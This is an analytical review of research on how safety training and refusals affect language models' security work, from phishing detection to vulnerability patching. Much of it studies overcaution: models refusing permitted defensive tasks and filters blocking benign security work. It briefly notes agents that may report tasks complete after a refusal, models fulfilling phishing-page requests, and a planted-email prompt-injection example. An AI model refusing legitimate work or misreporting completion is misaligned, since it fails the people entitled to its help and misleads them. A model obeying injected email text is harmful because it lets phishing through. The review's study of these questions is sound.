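All the models except the smallest separate malware from benign code about equally well. They differ mainly in how readily they answer "malware". Llama has much higher recall than Mistral, but it also raises many more false alarms. If a company scanned 10,000 files, of which 100 were malicious, at these rates Llama would flag about 3,160 files to catch 95, and Mistral about 260 to catch 66.

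A comparison across five companies cannot show that different safety training caused the different thresholds. Meymani and colleagues tested no base versions, so a model could have had its threshold before post-training. They used one prompt, so some of the difference may be word bias. They also extracted each verdict by searching the reply for keywords and do not report how many replies were refusals.

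A prompt can move the threshold just as far without changing the weights. *ChatSpamDetector*, a 2024 study of phishing detection, tested the same models with a short prompt and a detailed one. The models are long out of date, but the study reports enough counts to calculate both measures for 1,010 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones.

| Model and prompt | Phishing caught | Legitimate email flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
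|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, short | 69.0% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed | 97.0% | 3.2% | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2, short | 78.2% | 0.9% | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2, detailed | 94.1% | 36.1% | 1.9 | −0.6 |

The detailed prompt made both models more likely to flag an email. *ChatSpamDetector* (2024) credits it with reducing false alarms, but the counts show an increase for both of these models. The detailed prompt also made GPT-3.5 better at telling phishing from legitimate emails and Llama 2 much worse. As a result, Llama 2 looked like the better detector in tests with the short prompt, and GPT-3.5 in tests with the detailed one.

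### Phishing detection across models and data sets

Rankings also depend on which emails the researchers use. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on corporate email from Enron, on the more varied SpamAssassin collection and on a newer phishing collection. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to label emails, once on Enron alone and once on all three collections. Their experiment concerns training on the task itself, not RLHF. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

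| Test emails | Training on the task | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | None | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Enron | None | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| All three | None | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All three | All three | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Each model comes first in at least one row. Llama leads on SpamAssassin before fine-tuning, but it gains least from training on the combined collection, where Gemma goes from last place to first. This table could not show a 10-point effect of the three companies' RLHF on phishing detection, because changing the test emails or training data moves the scores by up to 40 points.

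Llama scored lower after training on varied email than after training on Enron, and Bobe and colleagues conclude from this that it failed to generalise. But the two scores come from different test sets, and the combined set may be harder. The tables omit the Enron-trained models' scores on the other two collections, which would measure transfer directly.

An analysis of which words drove individual classifications gives better evidence of a transfer problem. Gemma, trained on all three collections, classed a promotional newsletter as legitimate because phrases such as "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". It had apparently learned to associate a professional tone with legitimacy, and a careful phisher can imitate that tone.

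The labels are also unreliable. Some obvious scams, including a "Nigerian prince"-style appeal, were labelled "legitimate", so a model lost points for catching them. Bobe and colleagues used the trained Gemma model to look for more errors, and its high-confidence predictions contradicted 18% of all labels. That figure is probably too high, because the same model's predictions matched the labels on 91% of the held-out test emails and so contradicted only 9% there.

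Output format also affects measured performance. In another experiment, the models learned to list warning signs before giving a verdict. Llama's precision, averaged over both classes, was 99.9%, but its recall was 57%. Both figures can hold only if nearly every verdict was right (almost perfect answer quality, in Li and colleagues' terms) but about 43% of the emails received no valid verdict (poor coverage), which the scoring program counted as an error.

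### Reasons to expect a gain

RLHF may improve results by making a model better at following instructions, so that more of its replies contain the verdict the analyst asked for. Weerawardhena and colleagues had to put five worked examples in the prompt because their base model could not follow precise instructions. But SFT already provides much of this improvement, and RedSage's results on the matching task suggest that preference training can make short, fixed-format answers less reliable.

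Another argument is that a model learns what harm looks like from people's judgements of harmful answers. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) compared models after SFT, PPO and DPO, and reports that in most of its preference pairs the rejected answer was more toxic than the preferred one. A model could therefore in principle learn to detect toxicity from these data. However, the study measured only the toxicity of the models' own output, which rose slightly after SFT and fell slightly after PPO or DPO, with a negligible net effect.

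A model's output is a poor guide to what it can recognise. *GuardPhish* (2026) found that several open models were good at detecting the intent behind requests for phishing material but still fulfilled them. Phi-3 14B gave a substantive reply to 99.5% of requests for phishing web pages, and 82% of those replies were ready to use. Strong refusal behaviour is evidently not necessary for recognising phishing, which weakens the idea that detection depends on safety training. The finding does not rule out that safety training helps, because all these models had been through some kind of post-training.

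### Reasons to expect a loss

Refusal is the best-documented way that detection gets worse. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) tested models on hateful posts that combine images and text. Most of the models almost never refused to classify a post, but GPT-5 often did, including 90 times in two categories of posts with explicitly hateful elements. Many such posts were satire or condemnation, where a moderator most needs a judgement of the whole post. When GPT-5 was asked to act as a judge ruling on a case, its refusals fell to 77 posts, or 6.5% of the total, so much of the lost coverage could be recovered without changing the model's weights. But GPT-5 is a commercial product, so the study cannot show that RLHF caused the refusals.

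Researchers disagree about how to score refusals. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* leaves them out of its main results. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) counts every refusal as a verdict of "hateful", on the assumption that hateful content triggered the filter. Under that rule, a model that refused every item would have perfect recall. Leaving refusals out also distorts the results if they are concentrated in certain material. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text in neutral language. The models refused more often when the text was more toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics. If the same holds for classification, a score that excludes refusals covers disproportionately mild examples.

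A model that has learned to be careful about harm might also flag harmless content. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a set of emails of which 10% were phishing. With a structured prompt, Grok-3 caught 97.5% of the phishing, but only 34% of the emails it flagged were phishing. It wrongly flagged about 21% of legitimate emails, against about 7% for GPT-4o, which caught 87.5% of the phishing. (The published F1 score for Grok-3 is 0.46, but its precision and recall give 0.51, so the figures need some caution.) Grok-3 did much better with a plainer prompt. Nothing connects this over-flagging to RLHF in particular.

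GPT-4's calibration results and the loss of variety that Liu measured suggest that alignment may make a model's confidence less useful for sorting email. In *ChatSpamDetector*, GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each email was and gave scores as high as 8 and 9 to legitimate emails it wrongly flagged. An analyst reviewing only the borderline scores would have missed those mistakes. But the study had no base model for comparison, so it does not show that post-training caused the problem.

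### Fine-tuning on security data

A security team can improve its detector by training a model on the task, without first settling the question. *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned small models on labelled emails with explanations. After this training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and a Llama model with 70 billion. The emails came from two older public collections, and given the changes in ranking that Bobe and colleagues observed, there is reason to test such a model on a company's own mail.

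Preference training seems a poor choice for detecting phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) applied DPO directly to phishing verdicts and got better results from ordinary classification training. The comparison may be unfair to DPO, because two Llama models had training losses above 1.4, whereas the standard DPO loss starts at $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. If that loss was used, the models were ranking the verdicts worse than before training, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

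Fine-tuning on security data can also weaken a model's defences. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) trained seven open models on 54,928 instructions and responses about malware, phishing and other attacks, then tested them for ten kinds of vulnerability on a scale from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Every model scored lower in every category after this training. Llama 3.1 8B's score against prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the input to change the model's behaviour, fell from 0.95 to 0.15. This weakness matters for phishing detection because the attacker writes the email being checked and could hide a line in it telling the model to classify it as legitimate.

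The same training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 10,000 security questions from 71% to 89%. Some of the gains in other models probably reflect better answer formatting. Phi 3 Mini, for example, rose from 5% to 19%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The study did not include a model trained for as long on ordinary text, a control that Shi and colleagues used, so the malicious subject matter may not have caused the loss of security.

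The same three researchers tested a remedy in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025). They had DeepSeek-R1 reword every training example to add warnings about misuse, a statement of legal limits and an explanation of the defensive use, while keeping the technical content. With a different set of attacks, Llama 3 8B failed 8.6% of the prompt-injection tests before fine-tuning, 63.2% after training on the original data and 4.5% after training on the reworded data. The other three models followed the same pattern. On misinformation tests, rewording the data prevented most of the damage, but all four models still failed slightly more often than before fine-tuning.

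The result is promising, but ElZemity and colleagues don't report the reworded models' accuracy on security questions or detection, though they state that the rewording preserves technical usefulness. They also don't report how often the models refuse legitimate requests, which matters because a model that refused more of everything would look safer on many of these tests. The follow-up did not include Llama 3.1 8B, so nobody has shown that the method would prevent that model's fall from 0.95 to 0.15.

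A team that needs only verdicts can avoid the trade-off by training a separate classifier and leaving the assistant unchanged. In *GuardPhish*, DistilBERT, a small text classifier, reached 98.3% accuracy on the study's own data. DistilBERT cannot explain a verdict to an analyst, but an assistant with its original safeguards intact could.

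## Vulnerability analysis with refusal training intact and reduced

Defenders repairing a flaw in a program describe it in much the same words as attackers exploiting it, so a model trained to refuse attackers may also fail to help defenders. Li and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Refusal* on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. They compared each company's own version, which they call aligned, with a public version that someone outside the company had modified to refuse less.

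### From detection to repair

The study has five tasks. In detection, the model decides whether a piece of code is vulnerable. In classification, it names the type of weakness, using the same standard list as RedSage's matching task. The other three tasks are to point out the vulnerable lines, find the lines that cause the vulnerability (for example, where a missing check belongs), and write a patch.

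Li and colleagues worded the requests in three ways. The neutral wording asks for an ordinary code review, the authorised wording calls the work an authorised security review, and the third uses more security terms. Both versions in a pair always output the most likely next token, which removes random variation between runs.

The table gives the scores for the first four tasks, averaged over the three wordings. Line overlap is an F1 score, $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, where $A$ is the set of lines the model named and $B$ is the set of correct lines. A model that names four lines, including one of the two correct ones, scores 33%.

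| Task | Measure | Gemma, aligned | Gemma, fewer refusals | Qwen, aligned | Qwen, fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Correct verdict | 58.42% | 57.22% | 55.67% | 56.83% |
| Classification | Exact match | 19.25% | 18.50% | 13.50% | 15.83% |
| Vulnerable lines | First line named is correct | 9.00% | 10.10% | 4.10% | 6.95% |
| | Line overlap | 3.84% | 4.00% | 2.08% | 3.91% |
| Root cause | First line named is correct | 29.44% | 28.33% | not tested | not tested |
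| | Line overlap | 9.34% | 10.08% | not tested | not tested |

### Detection and classification

All four models were poor at detection, where random guessing would score 50%. The aligned Gemma's lead of 1.2 points, or 43 more correct answers out of 3,600, could be chance. If the two versions disagree on 12% of the questions, the typical rate in Singh, the standard error is 0.6 points. It rises to 1.0 if the 3,600 questions are 1,200 programs, each shown with three wordings.

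The Qwen version with reduced refusals scored higher on detection than the aligned version, although fewer of its answers were usable (91.7% against 96.6%). Dividing each detection score by the share of usable answers gives an answer quality of 62.0% for the reduced-refusal version and 57.7% for the aligned one. This comparison may slightly favor the reduced-refusal version, because the programs for which it gave no usable answer may have been harder than the rest.

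Prompt wording affected the results more than the averages show. On detection, the aligned Qwen led by about 3 points under the neutral wording, but trailed by 1.7 points under the authorised wording and by 4.8 points when the prompt used more security terms.

Gemma's classification results show that such a change need not come from refusals. The aligned version named the right weakness for 92 of 400 programs (23.0%) under the neutral wording, 69 (17.25%) under the authorised wording and 70 (17.5%) with security terms. The two falls add up to 45 correct answers, but only 32 of the model's 1,200 replies were unusable, so at least some of the loss must come from wrong answers. The version with fewer refusals scored 18.0%, 18.75% and 18.75% on the same prompts, which suggests that the explicit wordings did not make the programs harder to classify. Those wordings do seem to have made the aligned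 model's answers less accurate.

### Vulnerable lines and root causes

Line localisation is the only task on which the version with fewer refusals did better in both model families. Li and colleagues tested it on 700 samples with three wordings each, for 2,100 answers per model. The Qwen version with fewer refusals named a correct line first 146 times, compared with 86 for the aligned version. That gap is more than two standard errors even if the three answers for each sample are always all right or all wrong. For Gemma, the counts are 212 and 189, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

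Neither version would be of much use to an analyst, because even the best of the four models was wrong about its first line nine times out of ten.

Li and colleagues conclude that explicit security wording generally shifts the advantage towards the versions with fewer refusals, but their larger test of line localisation does not fit this well. In Qwen, the gap between versions in correct first lines shrank from 3.4 points under the neutral wording to 3.1 under the authorised wording and 2.0 with security terms. In Gemma, it shrank from 1.3 to 0.9. Both versions got worse as the wording became more explicit, and the Qwen version with fewer refusals fell from 10.0% to 4.3%. Security terms evidently made this task harder in ways that reducing refusals did not fix.

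To test root-cause analysis, the researchers used only Gemma and 180 prompts from Vul4J, a collection of real vulnerabilities in Java projects. The aligned version's first line was correct 53 times, compared with 51 for the other version, but the aligned version was slightly behind on line overlap. These differences are too small to justify preferring either version.

### Writing a patch that works

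The two versions of Gemma differ most in repair. Li and colleagues took 59 Java vulnerabilities from Vul4J and asked for a patch under each wording, which gives 177 attempts per version. They put every reply through five checks. The reply must contain a patch that a program can read, the patch must apply to the source code, the project must compile, and a test that triggers the vulnerability must no longer succeed. The last check runs the project's wider set of tests.

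| Check | Neutral (59): aligned | Neutral (59): fewer refusals | Explicit (118): aligned | Explicit (118): fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 32 | 40 | 21 | 80 |
| Applies to the code | 29 | 38 | 15 | 77 |
| Compiles | 11 | 19 | 5 | 39 |
| Blocks the trigger | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Passes all tests | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The explicit columns combine the authorised wording and the wording with more security terms. Over 177 attempts each, the aligned version produced usable patches 29.9% of the time, and the version with fewer refusals did so 67.8% of the time. Out of 59 attempts per wording, the aligned version produced 32 usable patches under the neutral wording, 13 under the authorised wording and 8 under the wording with more security terms. The version with fewer refusals produced 40 under the neutral wording and averaged 40 under the two explicit ones.

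A user of the aligned model could therefore get four times as many usable Java patches by leaving out the security terms. It is less clear why the authorised wording did so badly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their three wordings mix a statement of authorisation with security terms, so the fall from 32 to 13 does not show that telling a model the work is authorised makes it less helpful.

Most of the difference arises before the patches are tested for whether they fix the flaw. Of the usable patches, 16 of 53 (30%) from the aligned version compiled, compared with 58 of 120 (48%) from the version with fewer refusals. Of the patches that compiled, 2 of 16 (13%) from the aligned version and 6 of 58 (10%) from the other passed every test. There is no sign that the version with fewer refusals produced better repairs among patches that compiled.

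### How much the Java counts can support

The early differences, in usable, applied and compiled patches, are unlikely to be due to chance. The 177 attempts are not independent, since each vulnerability appears three times, but even if all three attempts at a vulnerability always had the same result, each difference would be at least three standard errors.

If the attempts are treated as independent, the final counts of 2 and 6 give 95% confidence intervals of about 0.1% to 4% for the aligned version and 1% to 7% for the other. The intervals overlap even though they are too narrow, since the attempts share vulnerabilities and so are not independent.

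A fairer test counts each vulnerability once. The aligned version repaired two different vulnerabilities. The reduced-refusal version repaired between four and six, because its six successes cover four types of weakness and some may be repeat repairs of the same vulnerability. An exact sign test uses only the vulnerabilities that one version repaired and the other did not. In the most favourable case, the reduced-refusal version repaired both of the aligned version's vulnerabilities and four more. The p-value is then $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$, and it is higher in every other case. The data therefore cannot show that reducing refusals led to more complete repairs.

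To detect a difference of this size reliably, a study would need far more vulnerabilities. The two versions' successes differ by 4 in 177, or 2.3 points, and they can disagree on at most 8 in 177, or 4.5% of attempts. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.842)^2 \times 0.045}{0.0226^2} \approx 700$$

That is about twelve times the number of vulnerabilities in the study.

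The trigger test gives somewhat stronger evidence under the explicit wordings, where the aligned model had 0 successes and the model with reduced refusals had 10. Those ten successes could come from five to ten vulnerabilities, so the p-value is between 0.06 (for five) and 0.002 (for ten). Some of the patches the aligned model lost would probably have stopped the known attack.

### Neutral requests in other languages

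Li and colleagues repeated the repair test in Python and in C and C++, using only the neutral wording. The aligned Gemma did at least as well as the other version at almost every stage.

| Language | Cases | Usable patches: aligned | Usable patches: fewer refusals | Full repairs: aligned | Full repairs: fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 59 | 32 | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Python | 71 | 68 | 61 | 6 | 5 |
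| C and C++ | 65 | 62 | 54 | 7 | 4 |

The lead of 7 full repairs to 4 in C and C++ has a p-value of at least 0.25 and is no better established than the opposite lead in Java. The three languages together give 15 repairs against 10, with a p-value between 0.06 and 0.42 depending on how many cases both versions repaired. The last check also differs between languages, so the total is only a rough guide. These results leave little support for a general claim that refusal training makes a model worse at repair, though they do not show that the aligned model is better.

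In Python, C and C++ combined, 6 of the aligned version's 136 replies had no usable patch, against 21 for the version with reduced refusals. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p at most about 0.006). Reducing refusals should not by itself make a model produce fewer readable patches, so the two versions probably differ in other ways too.

The comparison between languages also suggests that refusals may not explain all the unusable Java replies. With neutral wording, the aligned model gave a usable patch in more than 95% of the Python and C or C++ cases but in only 54% of the Java cases. The version with fewer refusals also did worse in Java. Something about the Java task, such as the patch format or the size of the projects, probably made usable replies harder to produce. An unusable reply could be a refusal, advice in prose, or a patch with a formatting error. Refusal training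 seems to have caused the fall from 32 to 8, since the other version was hardly affected, but in some of those cases the model may have discussed the vulnerability and left out the code instead of openly declining.

### Separating permission from vocabulary

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues wrote prompts at four levels of security language, each with and without a statement that the work was an authorised internal review. The first level had no security terms, and the second described a mild review scenario. The third added one term for an attacker's tactic and one for a pattern of attack, and the fourth added two of each. Both versions of Gemma answered 300 line-localisation questions and 397 classification questions at every level, with the same code and scoring throughout.

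The version with fewer refusals did better at locating vulnerable lines in all eight combinations, though its largest lead without the authorisation statement was only 1.29 points. On classification, the aligned version did better at the lowest level, whether or not the prompt mentioned authorisation, but its relative performance fell when security language appeared. In straight-line fits to the results without the statement, the aligned version's score relative to the other version falls by 0.81 points per level for classification and 0.25 for localisation, or about 2.4 and 0.8 points from the lowest level to the highest. Li and colleagues present these slopes as descriptions of the data, which is appropriate because each line is fitted to only four points.

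The answers changed much more than the scores. Without the authorisation statement, the aligned version gave a different weakness type from its neutral answer on 28% to 33% of the programs, and the share rose with the amount of security language. The version with fewer refusals changed about 29% of its answers at each level. Some of these changes may not come from the security terms, because a slight change in a prompt can switch a model between two near-equal options. A control that reworded the neutral prompt without adding security language would show how much of the change the security terms cause. Since the version with fewer refusals changed its answers almost as often as the aligned one, refusal training can explain only a small part of the instability.

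For an analyst, this instability may matter more than the choice of model. If two analysts described the same code in different words, the same model would give them different classifications about three times in ten, with no refusal or other sign of a problem.

The experiment did not include repair, the task on which wording had the largest effect. Nobody has yet shown whether authorisation or vocabulary caused the loss of usable Java patches.

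### What the comparison isolates

Both versions in a pair share the same RLHF, so the study shows only what happens when a finished model refuses less. Li and colleagues also used existing altered models without modifying them. All four models had been quantised to roughly 4 bits per weight, and rounding can affect two sets of weights differently even at the same precision. The altered Qwen gave a lower share of usable answers, as did the altered Gemma in Python and in C and C++, which is evidence that more than refusals changed. A useful control would be a model altered to a similar extent without reducing refusals, which would show how much the alteration alone changes performance.

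The largest effect in the study therefore comes from one pair of models, one programming language and 59 vulnerabilities. It is still good evidence that a model can answer nearly every question about vulnerable code and then fail to supply the patch. A test of detection alone would have missed that failure.

### Developers' own unrestricted versions

Developers could make a cleaner comparison by training a model with and without refusals from the same starting point. OpenAI has done something close to this for its risk assessments. Its *o3-mini System Card* describes an unreleased model "not trained with safety refusals", which the company uses only to test the worst case. Its *Deep research System Card* describes a research version that lacked the final safety training but also had a different post-training procedure.

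These comparisons would be valuable for security, but the published text contains few of them. The two cards and OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, all from early 2025, describe tests in which a model searches for a secret string in a deliberately vulnerable system, but their text includes scores only for the released model. For the deep research model, OpenAI also adjusted the settings and tools of the research version in one test condition, but not those of the released version, so a gap between their scores in that condition would not reflect refusals alone.

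The same cards do give both scores for some biology tests. Those scores show how much the form of a test matters, though they are not evidence about security skills.

| Model | Biology test | Without full safety training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1,520 multiple-choice questions | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-4.5 | Correcting 108 laboratory protocols | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-4.5 | Long answers in five risk areas | 0% to 59% | 0% in all five |
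| o3-mini | Correcting 108 laboratory protocols | 18% | 23% |
| Deep research, with browsing | 350 virology questions | 62% | 55% |

GPT-4.5 scored zero on the long answers because it refused, while its multiple-choice score was almost the same in both versions. The 5-point difference for o3-mini is about five questions and could be chance. The 7-point gap for the deep research model is harder to attribute to chance, but its two versions also differ in the rest of their post-training.

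Researchers without an unrestricted version of a model can still set an upper limit on how much refusals lower its score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports one set of biology results twice, once as scored and once with every refusal or partial safe answer counted as correct. The earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% by the first method and 83.8% by the second. Its score without refusals would lie between the two, provided that the refusals did not affect the other answers. The same method would work for vulnerability detection, where each refusal removes at most one correct verdict. It would be of little use for Java repair, where the aligned Gemma left 124 of 177 attempts without a usable patch.

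### A released model trained to refuse less

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, August 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved security researchers. OpenAI trained it both to refuse less and to do better at certain specialist tasks. On an internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% with its usual external filters and 2.0% without them, so almost all of its refusals came from the model itself.

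The 95.0% measures coverage, not how many answers were correct. On tests of skill, the model with fewer refusals had mixed results against GPT-5.6 Sol. It did better in one test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, and in another of finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity. It did worse in a third test, which required finding vulnerabilities in a code repository and writing them up, and in a harder exploitation test that allowed 300 turns. The gap in the harder exploitation test narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

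Because GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra security training, its gains cannot be attributed to fewer refusals. Its losses are better evidence of the effect of reducing refusals, since they occurred despite that training. OpenAI attributes the weaker write-ups to reports that were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Han's Korean model similarly left out risk warnings. A defender who switched to GPT-5.6-Cyber to avoid refusals could therefore receive a vulnerability report with less of the detail needed to fix the flaw.

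## Refusals of legitimate security work

Li and colleagues wrote their own prompts, so their results do not show how often models refuse people doing real defensive work. The best evidence on that comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI examined 2,390 prompts from the competition and counted 291 refusals (12.2%), although the contest permits everything the students were doing.

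| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With a security term such as "exploit" | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
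| Without one | 11.6% |

All three models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date for current assistants. The rates also cannot be attributed to RLHF, because Campbell and colleagues tested no base model or earlier checkpoint, though they name RLHF as one method developers use to teach refusal. The gap between Claude and Llama could come from any part of the two companies' post-training, or from a hidden prompt or filter.

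The refusal rates by task call for particular caution because the paper doesn't report the counts behind them. A rate of 43.8% could mean 7 refusals out of 16 prompts or 70 out of 160. It is also odd that system hardening has the highest rate. Campbell and colleagues argue that models refuse defensive work because it resembles an attack, but hardening resembles one less than malware analysis does.

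### What counted as a refusal

A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases. Some of these, such as "I can't help", are good evidence of a refusal, but others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", are common in useful security advice. An assistant that correctly explains a suspicious file might well use both, so some of the 34.3% of malware analysis replies counted as refusals may be good answers.

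Three of the researchers checked the program by reading 200 replies. The program flagged half of them as refusals, while a majority of the readers judged 35% to be refusals, and the two methods agreed on 80% of the replies. The program was therefore correct on 65 of the 100 replies it flagged and missed five refusals among the other 100.

The check does not support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds. The program flagged only 12.2% of all the replies but half of those in the sample, so flagged replies are heavily overrepresented in the sample. If the sample was 100 random flagged replies and 100 random unflagged ones, the full data would contain about 189 real refusals among the 291 flagged replies and 105 among the 2,099 unflagged ones. The total is 12.3% of all replies, almost exactly the published rate, though this estimate is rough because it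 depends on only five refusals that the program missed in the sample.

The overall refusal rate may be about right even if about a third of the replies counted as refusals were not refusals, because the program would have missed a similar number of real ones. Comparisons between groups of prompts are less reliable, since the program probably mistakes other replies for refusals more often on some subjects than on others.

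### Keywords and meaning

Prompts with at least one of 11 security terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest. The rest were just the other prompts in the collection, although Campbell and colleagues call them "semantically equivalent". A student who writes "payload" may also be asking for something more dangerous, so the terms alone may not explain the difference.

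The published percentages imply that only 118 prompts contained any of the study's 11 security terms, and that the models refused 36 of those prompts. The other 255 refusals, 88% of the total, were of prompts with none of these terms. Security terms may raise the chance of a refusal, but they cannot explain most of the refusals in this study.

To find out what predicts refusals, Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers on different descriptions of each prompt. One description was the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The embedding predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.827, where 0.5 is chance. Security terms and statements of authorisation together gave 0.572. The researchers infer that models respond to how close a request's meaning is to harmful content, not to individual words.

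This contrast arises partly because security terms appear in only 5% of prompts, so they cannot predict refusals well overall, even if they strongly affect whether a model refuses. If the models had refused all 118 prompts with a security term and still made 291 refusals in total, a predictor using only those terms would have had an AUC of only about 0.70.

The embedding result is good evidence that the content of a request affects whether the program flags the reply, but it does not show which content matters. An embedding also reflects a prompt's topic and the kind of output requested, so the classifier could have learned which topics lead to answers containing "potentially malicious". Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the boundary between answered and refused prompts represents. The boundary is not sharp, since the models had answered about two thirds of the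 ten prompts closest in meaning to each refused prompt.

### Why stating authorisation may not help

Students who said they were on the defending team, or that the work was authorised, got more refusals than those who did not. The difference could again come from the requests themselves, because people may be more likely to justify a request that sounds bad. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove these statements from prompts while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate for these prompts fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

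This is the study's only comparison of matched prompts, and it has a flaw. The paper describes rewriting the prompts that the models had refused. If the researchers rewrote only those, the refusal rate could not have risen. Models' responses are usually partly random, so some of the refused prompts might have been answered on a second attempt without rewriting. Resending the original prompts as a control would show how many.

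The published example is also less clear-cut than it looks. A student asked Llama for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, "to train our cyber athletes". Llama refused, then complied when the prompt was rewritten to say the tool was for a "cybersecurity challenge". The rewrite removed very little of the context, and attackers use this kind of tool.

The paper reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a security term and a statement of authorisation. The other published rates imply that this is five refusals out of ten prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81%. Li and colleagues provide better evidence that such statements can backfire. Their authorised wording sharply reduced the number of usable Java patches, though it also differed in vocabulary.

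Campbell and colleagues see a model's distrust of stated authorisation as a failure of safety training. It may be a reasonable inference. Anyone can type the words "I am authorised", and how much they should reassure a model depends on who tends to type them:

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{defender}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{attacker})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{defender})}$$

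Only about 6% of the competition prompts contained such a claim. If 12% of attackers' prompts contained one, the claim would double the odds that the writer was an attacker. The study has no data on attackers' prompts, so the true ratio is unknown, and working professionals may mention their authority more often than students do. But the formula shows why a claim that anyone can make can count against the person making it.

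The paper also doesn't establish how much the refusals hurt the students. Its methods section describes a test of whether teams with more refusals scored lower in the competition, but the paper gives no result. The students could also rephrase a refused request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues expect the harm to be greater for autonomous agents, which may report a task as complete after a refusal has stopped part of it, but they did not test any.

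### Measuring over-refusal on newer models

CyberSecEval 2, an earlier set of security tests, includes a "false refusal rate", the share of legitimate requests that a model declines. Campbell and colleagues describe its prompts as synthetic exercises in the style of hacking contests. With synthetic prompts, a researcher can change one word at a time and send every version to every model. The competition prompts are more realistic, but they were not varied this way, so the cause of each refusal is uncertain.

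The figures that developers have published for their 2026 models do not measure false refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced requests. One of them asks for a macOS program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the browser's saved cookies, which either an approved tester or a thief might need. A very low completion rate on such requests does not show how often the model refuses to help someone understand a suspicious log entry.

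The evidence that recent models refuse ordinary defensive work consists mainly of complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models, but it gives no number.

### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

The loudest complaints followed Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who wrote that it rejected anything even loosely connected with security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected similar reactions from people who check smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money in cryptocurrency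 systems. The head of one payments company said Fable 5 would not even look at his code, and the founder of a firm that makes a wallet recovery tool said it blocked ordinary app development.

These complaints show that the safeguards affected clearly defensive work, but not how common the problem was, because they come from people who had the problem and chose to post about it.

The cause was separate classifiers, not RLHF. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, these classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model. Fable 5 passed flagged security requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to a small group of defenders with some of the safeguards lifted. Defenders using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could therefore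 get different results from the same request, even though the two share an underlying model.

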